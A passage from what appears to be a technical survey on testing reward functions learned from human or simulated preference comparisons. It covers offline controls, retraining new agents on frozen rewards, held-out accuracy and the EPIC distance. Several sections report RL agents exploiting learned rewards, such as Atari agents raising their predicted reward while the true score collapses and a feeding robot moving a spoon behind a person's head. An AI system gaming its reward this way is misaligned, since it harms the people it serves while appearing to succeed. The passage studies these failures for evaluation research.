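| HalfCheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 | 11.4% |
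| HalfCheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 1,045.6 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 18.3 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 623.0 | 1.2% |
| Hopper-expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0.0% |
| **Kitchen-complete** | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0% |
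| Kitchen-mixed | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.7% |
| Kitchen-partial | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0% |

(The paper labels the scores in the second column only "Random". Its values are identical for all five HalfCheetah datasets, so they are probably the scores of a random policy, not of policies trained on random rewards.)

The last column measures how much performance drops without an informative reward. If $T$ is the score with the true reward and $A$, $Z$ and $R$ are the scores for the average reward, the zero reward and the random policy, then

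$$\text{loss} = \frac{\max\left(T-\max(A,Z,R),\,0\right)}{T-\min(A,Z,R)}$$

For Maze2D-Umaze, the loss was (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or 87%. On 12 of the 17 datasets, it was below 20%. On four of the five Hopper datasets, the constant average reward led to a higher score than the true reward.

Shin and colleagues judged the five datasets in bold suitable for testing learned rewards. The two mazes are the most convincing, because their data show a ball travelling to random places, and imitating them doesn't lead it to the goal. HalfCheetah-random is a weaker choice, because even the true reward trains a policy that barely moves, with a return of 11 compared with about 4,100 on the medium data. The kitchen percentages are also doubtful. For Kitchen-mixed, training with the average reward scored higher than training with the true reward, so the formula should give a loss of zero instead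 of 16.7%.

They conclude that training on expert data requires no reward, since imitating the expert is enough. Their scores are poor evidence for this. On HalfCheetah, AWR scored far lower with expert data than with medium data, whichever reward it used, so it failed to imitate the expert.

The result for zero rewards follows from AWR's formula, which gives each recorded action the weight

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R-V}{\beta}\right)$$

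Here $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V$ is the expected return from that state, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, then $R$ and $V$ are zero, every weight is 1, and the algorithm becomes behaviour cloning, which imitates all the recorded actions. A constant reward has the same effect if all recordings are equally long. Otherwise, their lengths contain information about the task, as early episode endings do in online training.

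These controls help show how much the learned reward contributed to OPRL's own results. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, OPRL scored 103.0 on HalfCheetah-medium and 93.5 on Maze2D-Umaze. A constant average reward would score 97.5 and 12.8. The learned reward therefore added about 5.5 points on HalfCheetah-medium and 81 in the maze, although the HalfCheetah score is higher. OPRL used at most 15 comparisons for the maze result.

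Shin and colleagues also say that choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice on all five selected datasets, but their table shows random choice doing better on Flow-Merge, with 110.1 against 89.0.

Another way to rule out imitation is to test policies on behaviour that the dataset does not contain. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), had already looked for tasks on which a trivial reward fails. In the 2023 study, policies learned to circle a maze anticlockwise from recordings of trips between random points, none of which showed a full circle. In a modified CartPole task, the pole was balanced for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings, and for 111 under the trained policy.

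### Why a wrong reward can train a good policy

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a policy trained on a wrong reward can do much better than the behaviour in the dataset. Their explanation is that a pessimistic algorithm in effect solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{while staying within the recorded data}$$

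The reward $\tilde r$ is whatever the dataset contains, whether or not it is correct. If it is zero everywhere, only the constraint remains. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. This tendency leads to a good policy when the data are biased so that staying within them requires doing the task reasonably well.

In Hopper, for example, a recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what happens afterwards. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step and the experimenter reverses it to −1. Falling after 200 steps would then give a total reward of −200, and staying up for 1,000 steps would give −1,000, so an ordinary algorithm would learn to fall. A pessimistic algorithm might assign a reward of −2 to each of the 800 missing steps. The total for falling would then be −1,800, making it better to stay up.

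This also explains how the policy can beat behaviour cloning. An action may be common in the recordings and still lead to a fall a second later. Behaviour cloning copies that action, but a pessimistic algorithm avoids it because it accounts for later consequences.

Li and colleagues tested five offline algorithms with rewards that were zero, random or reversed. They used 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks, with ten seeds per setting, and trained about 16,000 agents in total. The results depended on the data:

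- In Hopper-random, Hopper-medium and Walker2d-medium, longer recordings have higher returns. Two strongly pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally learned good policies from wrong rewards.
- On the expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards. This is much better evidence than the AWR scores that expert data need no reward.
- The medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d contain many ways of staying upright, some of them slow. Wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one there.
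- All HalfCheetah recordings have the same length. In most cases, wrong rewards at best matched behaviour cloning.
- On Meta-World, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally succeeded about as often as behaviour cloning or more often.

The effect of a wrong reward also depends on the algorithm. CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on all the Walker2d datasets except the expert one. The decision transformer was mostly insensitive to the reward, possibly because it does not explicitly maximise returns. A small gap between the true reward and a wrong one can therefore mean either that the data largely determine how well the policy performs or that the algorithm makes little use of any reward. The second explanation may apply to AWR on HalfCheetah-medium, where episode length can't help.

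Li and colleagues also suggest measuring how helpful a dataset is by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the lowest of the three wrong-reward scores. If the best return is 100 and the wrong rewards score 90, 85 and 80, the measure is 100/20, or 5. It is 1 if the lowest score is 0, and infinite if all three scores match the best return. For ATAC, it was infinite on the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d.

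### Controls and the share due to the learned reward

An offline score is therefore hard to interpret without controls that use the same dataset and algorithm:

- A zero or constant reward measures what the algorithm achieves without any information about the task.
- Random rewards add noise. If they are all positive, they also favour long recordings.
- A reversed reward is actively misleading. A high score with it is strong evidence that the data determine the result.
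- Behaviour cloning measures what imitation achieves. It is not a substitute for the other controls, because a pessimistic algorithm can beat it without a useful reward.

Yang, Hu and colleagues ran the three wrong-reward controls for OPRIDE, which is designed to learn from only ten comparisons. OPRIDE trains several reward networks and uses each to estimate the long-term value of every segment. It then selects for comparison the pair of segments whose estimated difference in value varies most across the networks. When training the policy, it gives future rewards less weight where the value estimates vary widely, since a high estimate there may be an error.

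The table shows normalised returns on seven Meta-World tasks over five seeds, and two shares calculated from them. The share due to the learned reward is $(S-S_0)/S$, where $S$ is the score with the learned reward and $S_0$ is the score of a control.

| Task | Zero | Random | Reversed | OPRIDE | Share, compared with zero | Share, compared with best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee Push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 | 87% | 87% |
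| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 | 65% | 37% |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 | 24% | 8% |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 | 3% | 3% |
| Push Wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 | 20% | 20% |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 | 27% | 3% |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 | 63% | 63% |

On Push, OPRIDE scored 59.1 and the zero reward scored 57.5, so the share is 1.6/59.1, or 3%. OPRIDE's score alone has an uncertainty of 5.4, so the learned reward may have added nothing. In another experiment in the same paper, OPRIDE with ten comparisons scored 50.9 on Push, less than the zero reward. On Sweep, the share is (78.5 − 29.0)/78.5, or 63%, and the gain is far too large to be due to chance.

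A low share doesn't necessarily mean the reward is bad. On Push Wall, the zero reward already scores 82, which leaves little room for improvement. Where a true-reward score is available, experimenters can instead divide the learned reward's gain by the true reward's gain. For OPRL in Maze2D-Umaze, this is (93.5 − 12.8)/(100 − 12.8), or 93%. On HalfCheetah-medium, the same calculation gives 5.5/2.5, or 220%. The true reward's gain there is so small that chance dominates the result, so the dataset can't show whether a reward is good.

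With ten comparisons, OPRIDE's reported average on ten Meta-World tasks was 65.3 (its ten scores average 67.3), compared with 57.0 for the best competing method and 30.4 for OPRL. But on six of the seven tasks in the table above, OPRL and another baseline, Preference Transformer, scored lower than the zero-reward control. A reward learned from ten comparisons can be worse than no reward, so beating such a baseline doesn't show that a learned reward is useful.

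Yang, Hu and colleagues attribute OPRIDE's advantage over the controls to their use of more difficult data. Li and colleagues' Meta-World recordings all came from a competent scripted policy, usually with added noise. In the OPRIDE datasets, only 5% of the recordings came from such a policy, and the rest came from a version of it that acted at random 80% of the time. The more difficult data probably weakens the helpful bias, but the zero-reward score on Push shows that some of the bias remains.

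On Push, behaviour cloning scored 1.2 and the zero reward scored 57.5. If behaviour cloning had been the only control, nearly all of OPRIDE's score would have seemed to come from the ten comparisons. OPRIDE did better with 100 comparisons, scoring 84.0, which raises the share of its score above the zero reward's to 32%.

### Recent results with 50 to 2,000 comparisons

*PAWS* uses behaviour cloning as its control, and for this method the choice makes sense. PAWS learns an advantage function, which measures how good an action is compared with the alternatives, much like the regret that Knox and colleagues propose. It adds up the advantages over a segment and then imitates the recorded segments with weights proportional to

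$$\exp\left(\frac{A(\text{segment})}{\lambda}\right)$$

where λ controls how strongly the policy favours the better segments. If every segment had the same advantage, all the weights would be equal and PAWS would be behaviour cloning. Its gain over behaviour cloning therefore measures what the comparisons contribute.

The experiments used recordings from four policies of different quality and ten seeds. The simulated teacher based its answers on how likely the best of these policies was to choose the recorded actions. The table shows average success rates over ten Meta-World tasks:

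| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |

PAWS outperformed behaviour cloning by only about 5 percentage points with 50 comparisons, but by 21 with 500. Behaviour cloning also improved by 11 points with the larger set, although it doesn't use the answers, presumably because more comparisons contain more recorded behaviour to imitate. Part of the improvement from 50 to 500 comparisons therefore comes from extra data rather than extra feedback.

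In the locomotion tasks, every episode lasted 250 steps, so the length of a recording did not indicate its quality. With 500 comparisons, the simple-network version of PAWS averaged a return of 1,023 on Walker2d, compared with 266 for behaviour cloning, and 882 on Ant, compared with 593. Ten people also labelled 50 pairs each for two robot-arm tasks. PAWS pressed a button in 56% of attempts and opened a door in 86%, compared with 45% and 74% for behaviour cloning.

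Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, tried to avoid the survival instinct by choosing different data. They used recordings from the DeepMind Control Suite in which the agent explored without a task. Their method, FB-PbRL, first learns from these recordings how actions affect which states the agent will visit later, along with a family of policies, each selected by a list of numbers $z$. It then uses the comparisons to find the right $z$. To do this, it represents each segment by a list of the same kind and applies the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the segment's summed reward with the similarity between its list and $z$. During this search, it also fine-tunes the representations and the policy.

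With 2,000 comparisons and five seeds, FB-PbRL had higher average returns than the best competing method in all four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Best competing method | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 847 |
| Point mass | 338 | 571 |

In a separate test on Quadruped, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

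A policy trained on exploratory data is less likely to succeed just by staying within the data, but a zero-reward run would test this directly. On the Walker walking task, the five competing methods all scored between 199 and 220, while FB-PbRL scored 962. Scores this similar could mean the five methods learned almost nothing from the comparisons. Yang, Hsu and colleagues ran a partial control for FB-PbRL by setting the weight of the comparisons to zero on two tasks. The method did worse than with any other weight they tried, which is good evidence that the comparisons helped on those tasks.

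The studies differ in both their controls and what they learn:

| Study | Comparisons | Learns an explicit reward | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Up to 15 for the mazes, more for other tasks | Yes | Zero and average reward |
| Yang, Hu and colleagues | 10 | Yes | Zero, random and reversed reward on seven tasks; behaviour cloning on four |
| *PAWS* | 50 and 500 | No | Behaviour cloning |
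| Yang, Hsu and colleagues | 2,000 | No | Comparisons given zero weight on two tasks |

### Methods without an explicit reward

Several offline methods, including Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), DPPO and OPPO, learn a policy from comparisons without fitting a reward function. CPL trains the policy to make the actions in preferred segments more likely than those in rejected ones, using the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula.

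These methods produce no reward function that an experimenter could inspect, compare with the true one or use to train a new agent. Their scores therefore measure how well the comparisons trained a policy and cannot be used to judge a reward function. It is still fair to compare their policies with those of reward-based methods, provided that the conclusion is about policies.

The PAWS advantage function looks more like a reward because it assigns a number to every step, but its success rate depends on how the policy uses those numbers. With 500 comparisons, the simple-network version succeeded in 78% of attempts when it weighted whole segments and 67% when it weighted each step separately. The transformer's rates were 78% and 63%. Comparisons constrain only the segment totals, while the usual offline procedure relies on separate step rewards, so a network can rank segments well and still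 train a poor policy.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues compared their method, which has no explicit reward, with a version that uses a Bradley–Terry reward network. The Bradley–Terry version scored lower in every case, with 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. Only its scores reflect the quality of a learned reward function.

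## Retraining a new agent on a frozen reward

In online training, researchers usually score the co-trained agent, which learned alongside the reward and supplied the behaviour for the comparisons. A high score shows that the whole process produced a good policy. To test whether the final reward can produce one by itself, researchers freeze the reward network (stop updating it) and train a new agent on it from scratch. This retrained agent can do much worse than the co-trained one.

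### Why a good co-trained agent can hide a bad reward

Suppose a reward network for Half-Cheetah correctly gives 1 per step for running but wrongly gives 2 for sliding on the back. If the co-trained agent discovers the slide, clips of it appear in the next feedback round, the teacher prefers running, and the refit lowers the reward for sliding. If the agent never tries sliding, the error stays in the network but doesn't affect that agent. Either way, the co-trained agent ends up running. A new agent starts with random movements, so it may land on its back early on and learn to slide, with no teacher to correct the reward.

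The co-trained agent doesn't have to learn the whole task from the final reward either. It may have learned to stay upright from the reward of round 5 and to run from that of round 20. By round 50, nearly all its clips show running, so the reward network mainly has to distinguish fast running from slightly slower running. A new agent also needs useful rewards for its first clumsy steps. The early comparisons contain some information about such steps, but they make up a shrinking share of the data, and Christiano and colleagues dropped the oldest ones in their Atari experiments.

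### Frozen rewards in Atari

For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward from the best run with the full budget of 6,800 labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than online training in any game, even though its reward was complete from the start and never changed.

The new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that earned a high predicted reward but lowered the score. Weak optimisation can't explain this, since the agent was successfully maximising the reward it was given.

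Similar drops occurred during online training, especially with noisy labels, but they were temporary. Once the agent had exploited a loophole often enough, the teacher saw clips of the behavior, and the next refits of the reward model could close the loophole. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only after the feedback had stopped.

Choosing the best of a few runs makes the comparison slightly harder to interpret, because part of that run's score is due to luck. A new agent would probably score somewhat lower even if the reward were sound. Luck doesn't explain why the predicted reward and the score moved in opposite directions, although the published curves show only one run per game.

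### More training between labels

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused their experiments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* mainly on retraining. They used a version of Half-Cheetah whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A simulated teacher, with the same kind of random errors as Stoc, made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The method was close to PEBBLE without its exploratory pre-training.

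They varied only how long the co-trained agent trained between rounds, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The agent took between 1 million and 8 million steps over the whole run, or 20,000 to 160,000 per round. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward, using the same algorithm and settings as for the co-trained agent.

More training raised the co-trained agent's true return but lowered the retrained agents' true return. An experimenter who looked only at the co-trained agent's return, the usual score, would therefore have picked the setting with the worst rewards. The 50 retrained agents in each setting were trained on only ten reward functions, so they provide less information than 50 independent runs.

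McKinney and colleagues looked for the cause in the labelled segments. In an example run of 8 million steps, the segments were concentrated at high true rewards, while those from a run of 1 million steps covered the range of true rewards much better. They suggest that the network overfits to good behaviour and guides an untrained policy poorly.

To see how this could happen, suppose that the agent needs 400,000 steps to learn to run well. The teacher makes about 800 of the 2,000 comparisons before then if rounds are 20,000 steps apart, but only about 100 if they are 160,000 steps apart.

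This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed both the training time and the segments. To test it directly, one could take a run with 8 million steps, replace some of its late comparisons with comparisons of early segments, refit the reward and retrain. If the retrained agents recovered, the spread of the segments would be the likely cause.

The effect also did not appear in a simpler task, a 10-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner. The retrained agents did slightly better there than the co-trained ones, and extra training did not noticeably hurt them. McKinney and colleagues suspect that gradual damage is unlikely in such a small task because the agent either finds the best policy for each reward or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

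### The two-room task

In another grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside room, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. The co-trained agent soon stays inside, so few comparisons cover the outside room. McKinney and colleagues used 20 seeds to compare a single reward network with an ensemble of five, whose average served as the reward.

The co-trained agents did about equally well whether the reward came from a single network or an ensemble. With a single network, some retrained agents did much better than their co-trained counterparts, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the ensemble, every retrained agent did at least as well as its counterpart. The task is small enough to calculate a near-optimal policy for each reward directly, so the failures must come from the rewards, not the new agents' training.

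The ensemble helps because the networks' predictions differ where they have little data. Suppose the true reward is 10 per step inside the room and 0 outside, and a network's errors in the roughly 200 outside cells vary independently with a standard deviation of 4. The largest of these errors will typically be about 11, enough to make a new agent leave the room. Averaging five networks with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √5, which reduces the largest error to about 5. Averaging would not reduce an error that all the networks share.

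### Which claims need a retraining test

McKinney and colleagues state that their tasks and true rewards are simple and that failures in harder tasks may have other causes. They add that ensembles and shorter training will not necessarily help at a larger scale. They also raise an objection to their own approach, which is that someone who only needs a policy that works reasonably well in the training environment can keep the co-trained agent and discard the reward. They answer that such a method learns a policy from preferences, with the reward as a training aid, and should not be described as learning a reward function.

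The objection is right for that user. It doesn't help someone who wants to train a stronger algorithm later, use a different network or move to another environment. The tests support different claims:

| Test | Claim supported by a good result |
|---|---|
| Score the co-trained agent | The procedure produces a good policy in this environment while feedback continues |
| Retrain with the same algorithm and task | The frozen reward can train a policy from scratch |
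| Retrain with another algorithm or stronger optimisation | The reward does not rely on the first agent's limited ability to exploit it |
| Retrain in a changed scene, task or robot | The reward remains useful under that particular change |

Some ordinary experiments include part of a retraining test. When Metcalf and colleagues reran PEBBLE, for example, the agent trained on a fixed reward after the last feedback round, but it started that phase with a policy that had already learned much of the task.

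### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

A reward can fail a new agent even when the comparisons include plenty of good and bad behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, added varying amounts of random action to an expert policy, and collected 52,326 simulated comparisons of the results for each of three robot-arm tasks. They then trained new policies on the fixed reward for a million steps, with three seeds. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the result for the policy trained on the learned reward, then for the one trained on the true reward:

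| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0; 3.4 | −42.7; −5.6 | 10%; 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 277.2; 124.0 | −27.4; 128.9 | 60%; 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6; 10.3 | −47.2; 248.4 | 1%; 97% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy had a higher learned return than the policy trained on the true reward. If the optimiser had failed, the policy trained on the true reward would probably have had the higher learned return as well. The problem was therefore in the learned reward, and better optimisation would not have fixed it.

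In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin very fast. High speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in those data. In the feeding task, most recordings approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute one. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but it exploited the penalty too and did even worse.

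### Stronger optimisation of a fixed reward

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) varied how hard an optimiser searches against a frozen reward. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At every step, it generates 256 variations of that policy's next 20 actions, scores them with the learned reward and executes the first action of their weighted average. Harder search gives more weight to the highest-scoring variations.

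| Task | Reward | True return, lighter search | True return, harder search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | True reward | 884 | 980 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,000 crowd comparisons | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper | True reward | 575 | 396 |
| Hopper | 2,000 crowd comparisons | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer Open | 500 simulated comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer Open | 2,000 simulated comparisons | 899 | 948 |
| Plate Slide | 500 simulated comparisons | 950 | 436 |
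| Plate Slide | 2,000 simulated comparisons | 977 | 319 |

The planner used the true simulator to predict the results of its actions, so errors in a learned model of the environment can't explain the drops. The true-reward rows are still needed to tell whether the learned reward caused them. On Half-Cheetah, searching harder helped with the true reward but hurt with the learned one, which suggests that the learned reward was the cause. On Hopper, it hurt with both, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and misses later falls.

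With 300 human comparisons, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, and harder search opened it in none. Accuracy on held-out labels was between 75% and 97% across the experiments, so it gave little warning. A simplified form of the search shows why. Let $J$ be the true return of a plan and $\hat J$ its learned return, and weight each plan by $1+(\hat J-\text{mean of }\hat J)/\lambda$, where a smaller $\lambda$ means harder search. As long as no weight is negative, the expected true return of a plan drawn with these weights changes by

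$$\text{gain} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_J\,\sigma_{\hat J}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between true and learned returns over the planner's own candidates, and $\sigma_J$ and $\sigma_{\hat J}$ are the standard deviations of those returns. With $\sigma_J=10$, $\sigma_{\hat J}=1$ and $\lambda=4$, a correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of 1.25, and a correlation of −0.2 gives a loss of 0.5. The gain depends on how well the two returns agree on the new plans, whereas held-out accuracy measures agreement only on the old segments. Consistent with this, Bakshi and Bose found that labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most, which matches the advantage of continued feedback in Atari.

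A policy can also exploit a learned reward while its success rate rises. In *CriticHack* (2026), fine-tuning a robot policy against a learned visual reward raised its success rate at opening a drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. The same happened with a second reward model and on a physical robot. Counting each kind of failure separately would reveal such a change.

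### Transfer to new scenes, tasks and robots

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* introduced ReCouPLe, which adds a written reason to each comparison. Suppose a teacher always prefers the clip in which the robot handles the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube is always red. The network can't learn from the comparisons alone whether size or colour matters. ReCouPLe represents the behaviour and the reason ("the cube is larger") as lists of numbers. It splits the behaviour's list into a part that lines up with the reason and a remainder, and trains the network to predict the preference from the first part.

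The tests then swapped the colours. When the reward network took joint and object readings as input and learned two tasks, the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward on picking up the larger cube fell from 95% to 60%. The accuracy of the stricter version of ReCouPLe, which requires the remainder to contribute equally to both clips, fell from 99% to 82%. When the input was images, the ordinary reward's accuracy fell to 17%, so it usually followed colour. With four tasks, however, an ordinary reward trained on all of them scored 91% on pulling, against 86% for ReCouPLe.

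To test transfer to a new task, the researchers trained the network on 2,000 comparisons for each of three Meta-World tasks: pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking and placing it over a wall. They then applied the learned reward to picking and placing without a wall, with no new comparisons. The two versions of ReCouPLe ranked 66% and 63% of the pairs correctly, while the ordinary reward ranked 55% correctly, barely better than guessing.

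New policies trained offline on these rewards followed the same pattern over three seeds, and both versions of ReCouPLe beat the baselines. All the methods used the same recordings, so the gain can't come from the data alone. However, offline algorithms stay close to the recordings, and a new agent that explores freely might still find errors in a reward that ranks a third of pairs wrongly. The tests used simulated robots and generated reasons, and the method assumes that the reasons are reliable. ReCouPLe still reached 78% on the colour-swapped picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

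Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*PrefO2O*, 2026) collected 100 human comparisons for each source task, then transferred the reward to new tasks and other robot arms. Performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the source and target robots differed, with five seeds. But the method keeps updating the reward on the new task, using labels it infers from similar source comparisons. Removing the old reward made learning slower or worse, so an old reward can be a useful starting point, but the result doesn't show that it would work if frozen.

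A frozen reward can also fail when the dynamics change, for example through different friction or a heavier limb. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned rewards from demonstrations instead of comparisons. When rewards transferred perfectly between the dynamics, the choice of dynamics for the demonstrations made no difference. As the dynamics became more diverse, methods that learned from only one of them increasingly stopped improving. A similar test for comparisons would collect labels under several dynamics, then train a new agent under dynamics absent from the reward network's training data.

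### A protocol for a retraining test

Retraining needs more simulation but no new labels, so experimenters can also use it for rewards learned from people. The following procedure combines the safeguards from these studies:

1. Decide which claim to test, and fix the task, the training length and the final measure in advance.
2. Learn several rewards from different seeds. Keep all of them, not only the one with the best co-trained agent. McKinney and colleagues used ten per setting.
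3. Save each co-trained policy and its true return. Freeze the reward network, including every member of an ensemble and any constants used to rescale its output.
4. Train several new agents on each reward, with random initial weights and an empty replay buffer. Begin with the co-trained agent's algorithm and settings, and train for at least as many steps.
5. Train agents with the same algorithm on the true reward and on a constant reward. These controls show what the algorithm can achieve and how much the environment gives away.
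6. Record learned and true returns throughout training. Report the true return at the planned end, because picking each agent's best moment would hide a later collapse.
7. If a retrained agent does badly, run both its policy and a good one, such as the co-trained policy, and add up the learned reward for each. A higher total for the bad policy means that the reward is at fault. A higher total for the good policy means that the new agent failed to maximise the reward.
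8. Average the retrained agents for each reward before comparing methods, since agents that share a reward are not independent.
9. To support a broader claim, change the algorithm, the dynamics or the task one at a time, and repeat the true-reward control under each new condition.

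## Measures computed without training a policy

Training policies is usually the slowest part of testing a learned reward, and the resulting scores don't separate faults in the reward from faults in the optimiser. Held-out accuracy avoids both problems and needs only some extra comparisons. Reward distances also avoid them but need a true reward for reference. Both measures can expose a bad reward quickly, but neither can reliably replace training, because a reward can score almost perfectly on the test data and still have an error that a policy will learn to exploit.

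### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

To measure held-out accuracy, experimenters set aside some comparisons before fitting the reward network. They count how often the network gives the higher total reward to the segment that the teacher preferred. Guessing scores 50%. The upper limit depends on the teacher: if 10% of the labels are wrong, even the true reward scores about 90%. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared, since telling a fall from a sprint is easier than ranking two sprints.

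Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on a charging pad and 0 everywhere else. The learned reward is correct except in one corner of the room, where it gives 2 per step. Only 1% of the recorded segments include that corner. Two random segments both avoid it 98% of the time (0.99²), and the learned reward ranks all of those pairs correctly, so its accuracy is at least 98%. In a test set of 500 comparisons, only about 10 involve the corner.

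Now train a policy for episodes of 1,000 steps, with the pad and the corner each 100 steps away:

| Policy | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the pad and stay | 900 | 900 |
| Go to the corner and stay | 1,800 | 0 |

An optimiser that finds the corner will select it. If only 0.1% of the segments included the corner, accuracy would rise to at least 99.8%, but the best policy for the learned reward would be just as bad.

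The robot-arm rewards of Tien and colleagues, which trained bad policies despite 93 to 98% accuracy, failed in a similar way. In further experiments, even rewards with more than 99% accuracy sometimes trained bad policies, and higher validation accuracy sometimes went with worse performance. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds improved accuracy slightly but the policy drastically.

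### Different rewards with the same best policy

Subtracting one reward from the other at every step would not give a useful distance, because the size of the difference doesn't reflect how much the best policy changes. Doubling every reward changes all the values but leaves the best policy the same. If the rewards are all very small, reversing their signs hardly changes the values but turns the best policy into the worst.

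Potential shaping is another change that leaves the best policy the same. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 0 at the start, 4 halfway and 10 at the goal. Moving halfway adds 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6. Moving on to the goal adds 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, for a total of 8.1. But every later step at the goal adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted sum of these losses is also 8.1, so the net effect is 0. An agent that never leaves the start also gets 0, so shaping favours neither policy.

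Shaping changes the return of an endless episode by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy can't influence because it depends only on the starting state $s_0$. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that no other added term leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

Shaping can also make held-out accuracy understate how useful a learned reward is for training a policy. A short segment may include the gain of 3.6 for moving halfway but none of the later losses. The shaped reward would then rank it above a segment that stays at the start and earns a true reward of 1. An error-free teacher would prefer the segment that stays at the start, so this ranking would count as an error even though the shaped and true rewards have the same best policy.

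### How EPIC works

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both scaling and shaping. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, which is the set of transitions on which to compare the rewards. A transition is a state, an action and the next state. A random policy can supply a sample.
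2. Convert both rewards to a canonical form, which removes any shaping.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two canonical rewards over the sample, and convert it to a distance.

For the canonical form, let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ when the action and the next state are drawn independently at random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. The canonical reward is then

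$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Shaping lowers the reward for every move out of $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. This lowers $m(s)$ by the same amount, so subtracting $m(s)$ cancels the change. The term with $m(s')$ likewise cancels the change from $\Phi(s')$, and the last term removes the remaining constants.

Step 3 uses the Pearson distance. If ρ is the correlation between the canonical rewards, then

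$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of √(0.02/2) = 0.1. Identical rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards 0.71 and opposite rewards 1. Because of the square root, a distance of 0.01 requires a correlation of 0.9998.

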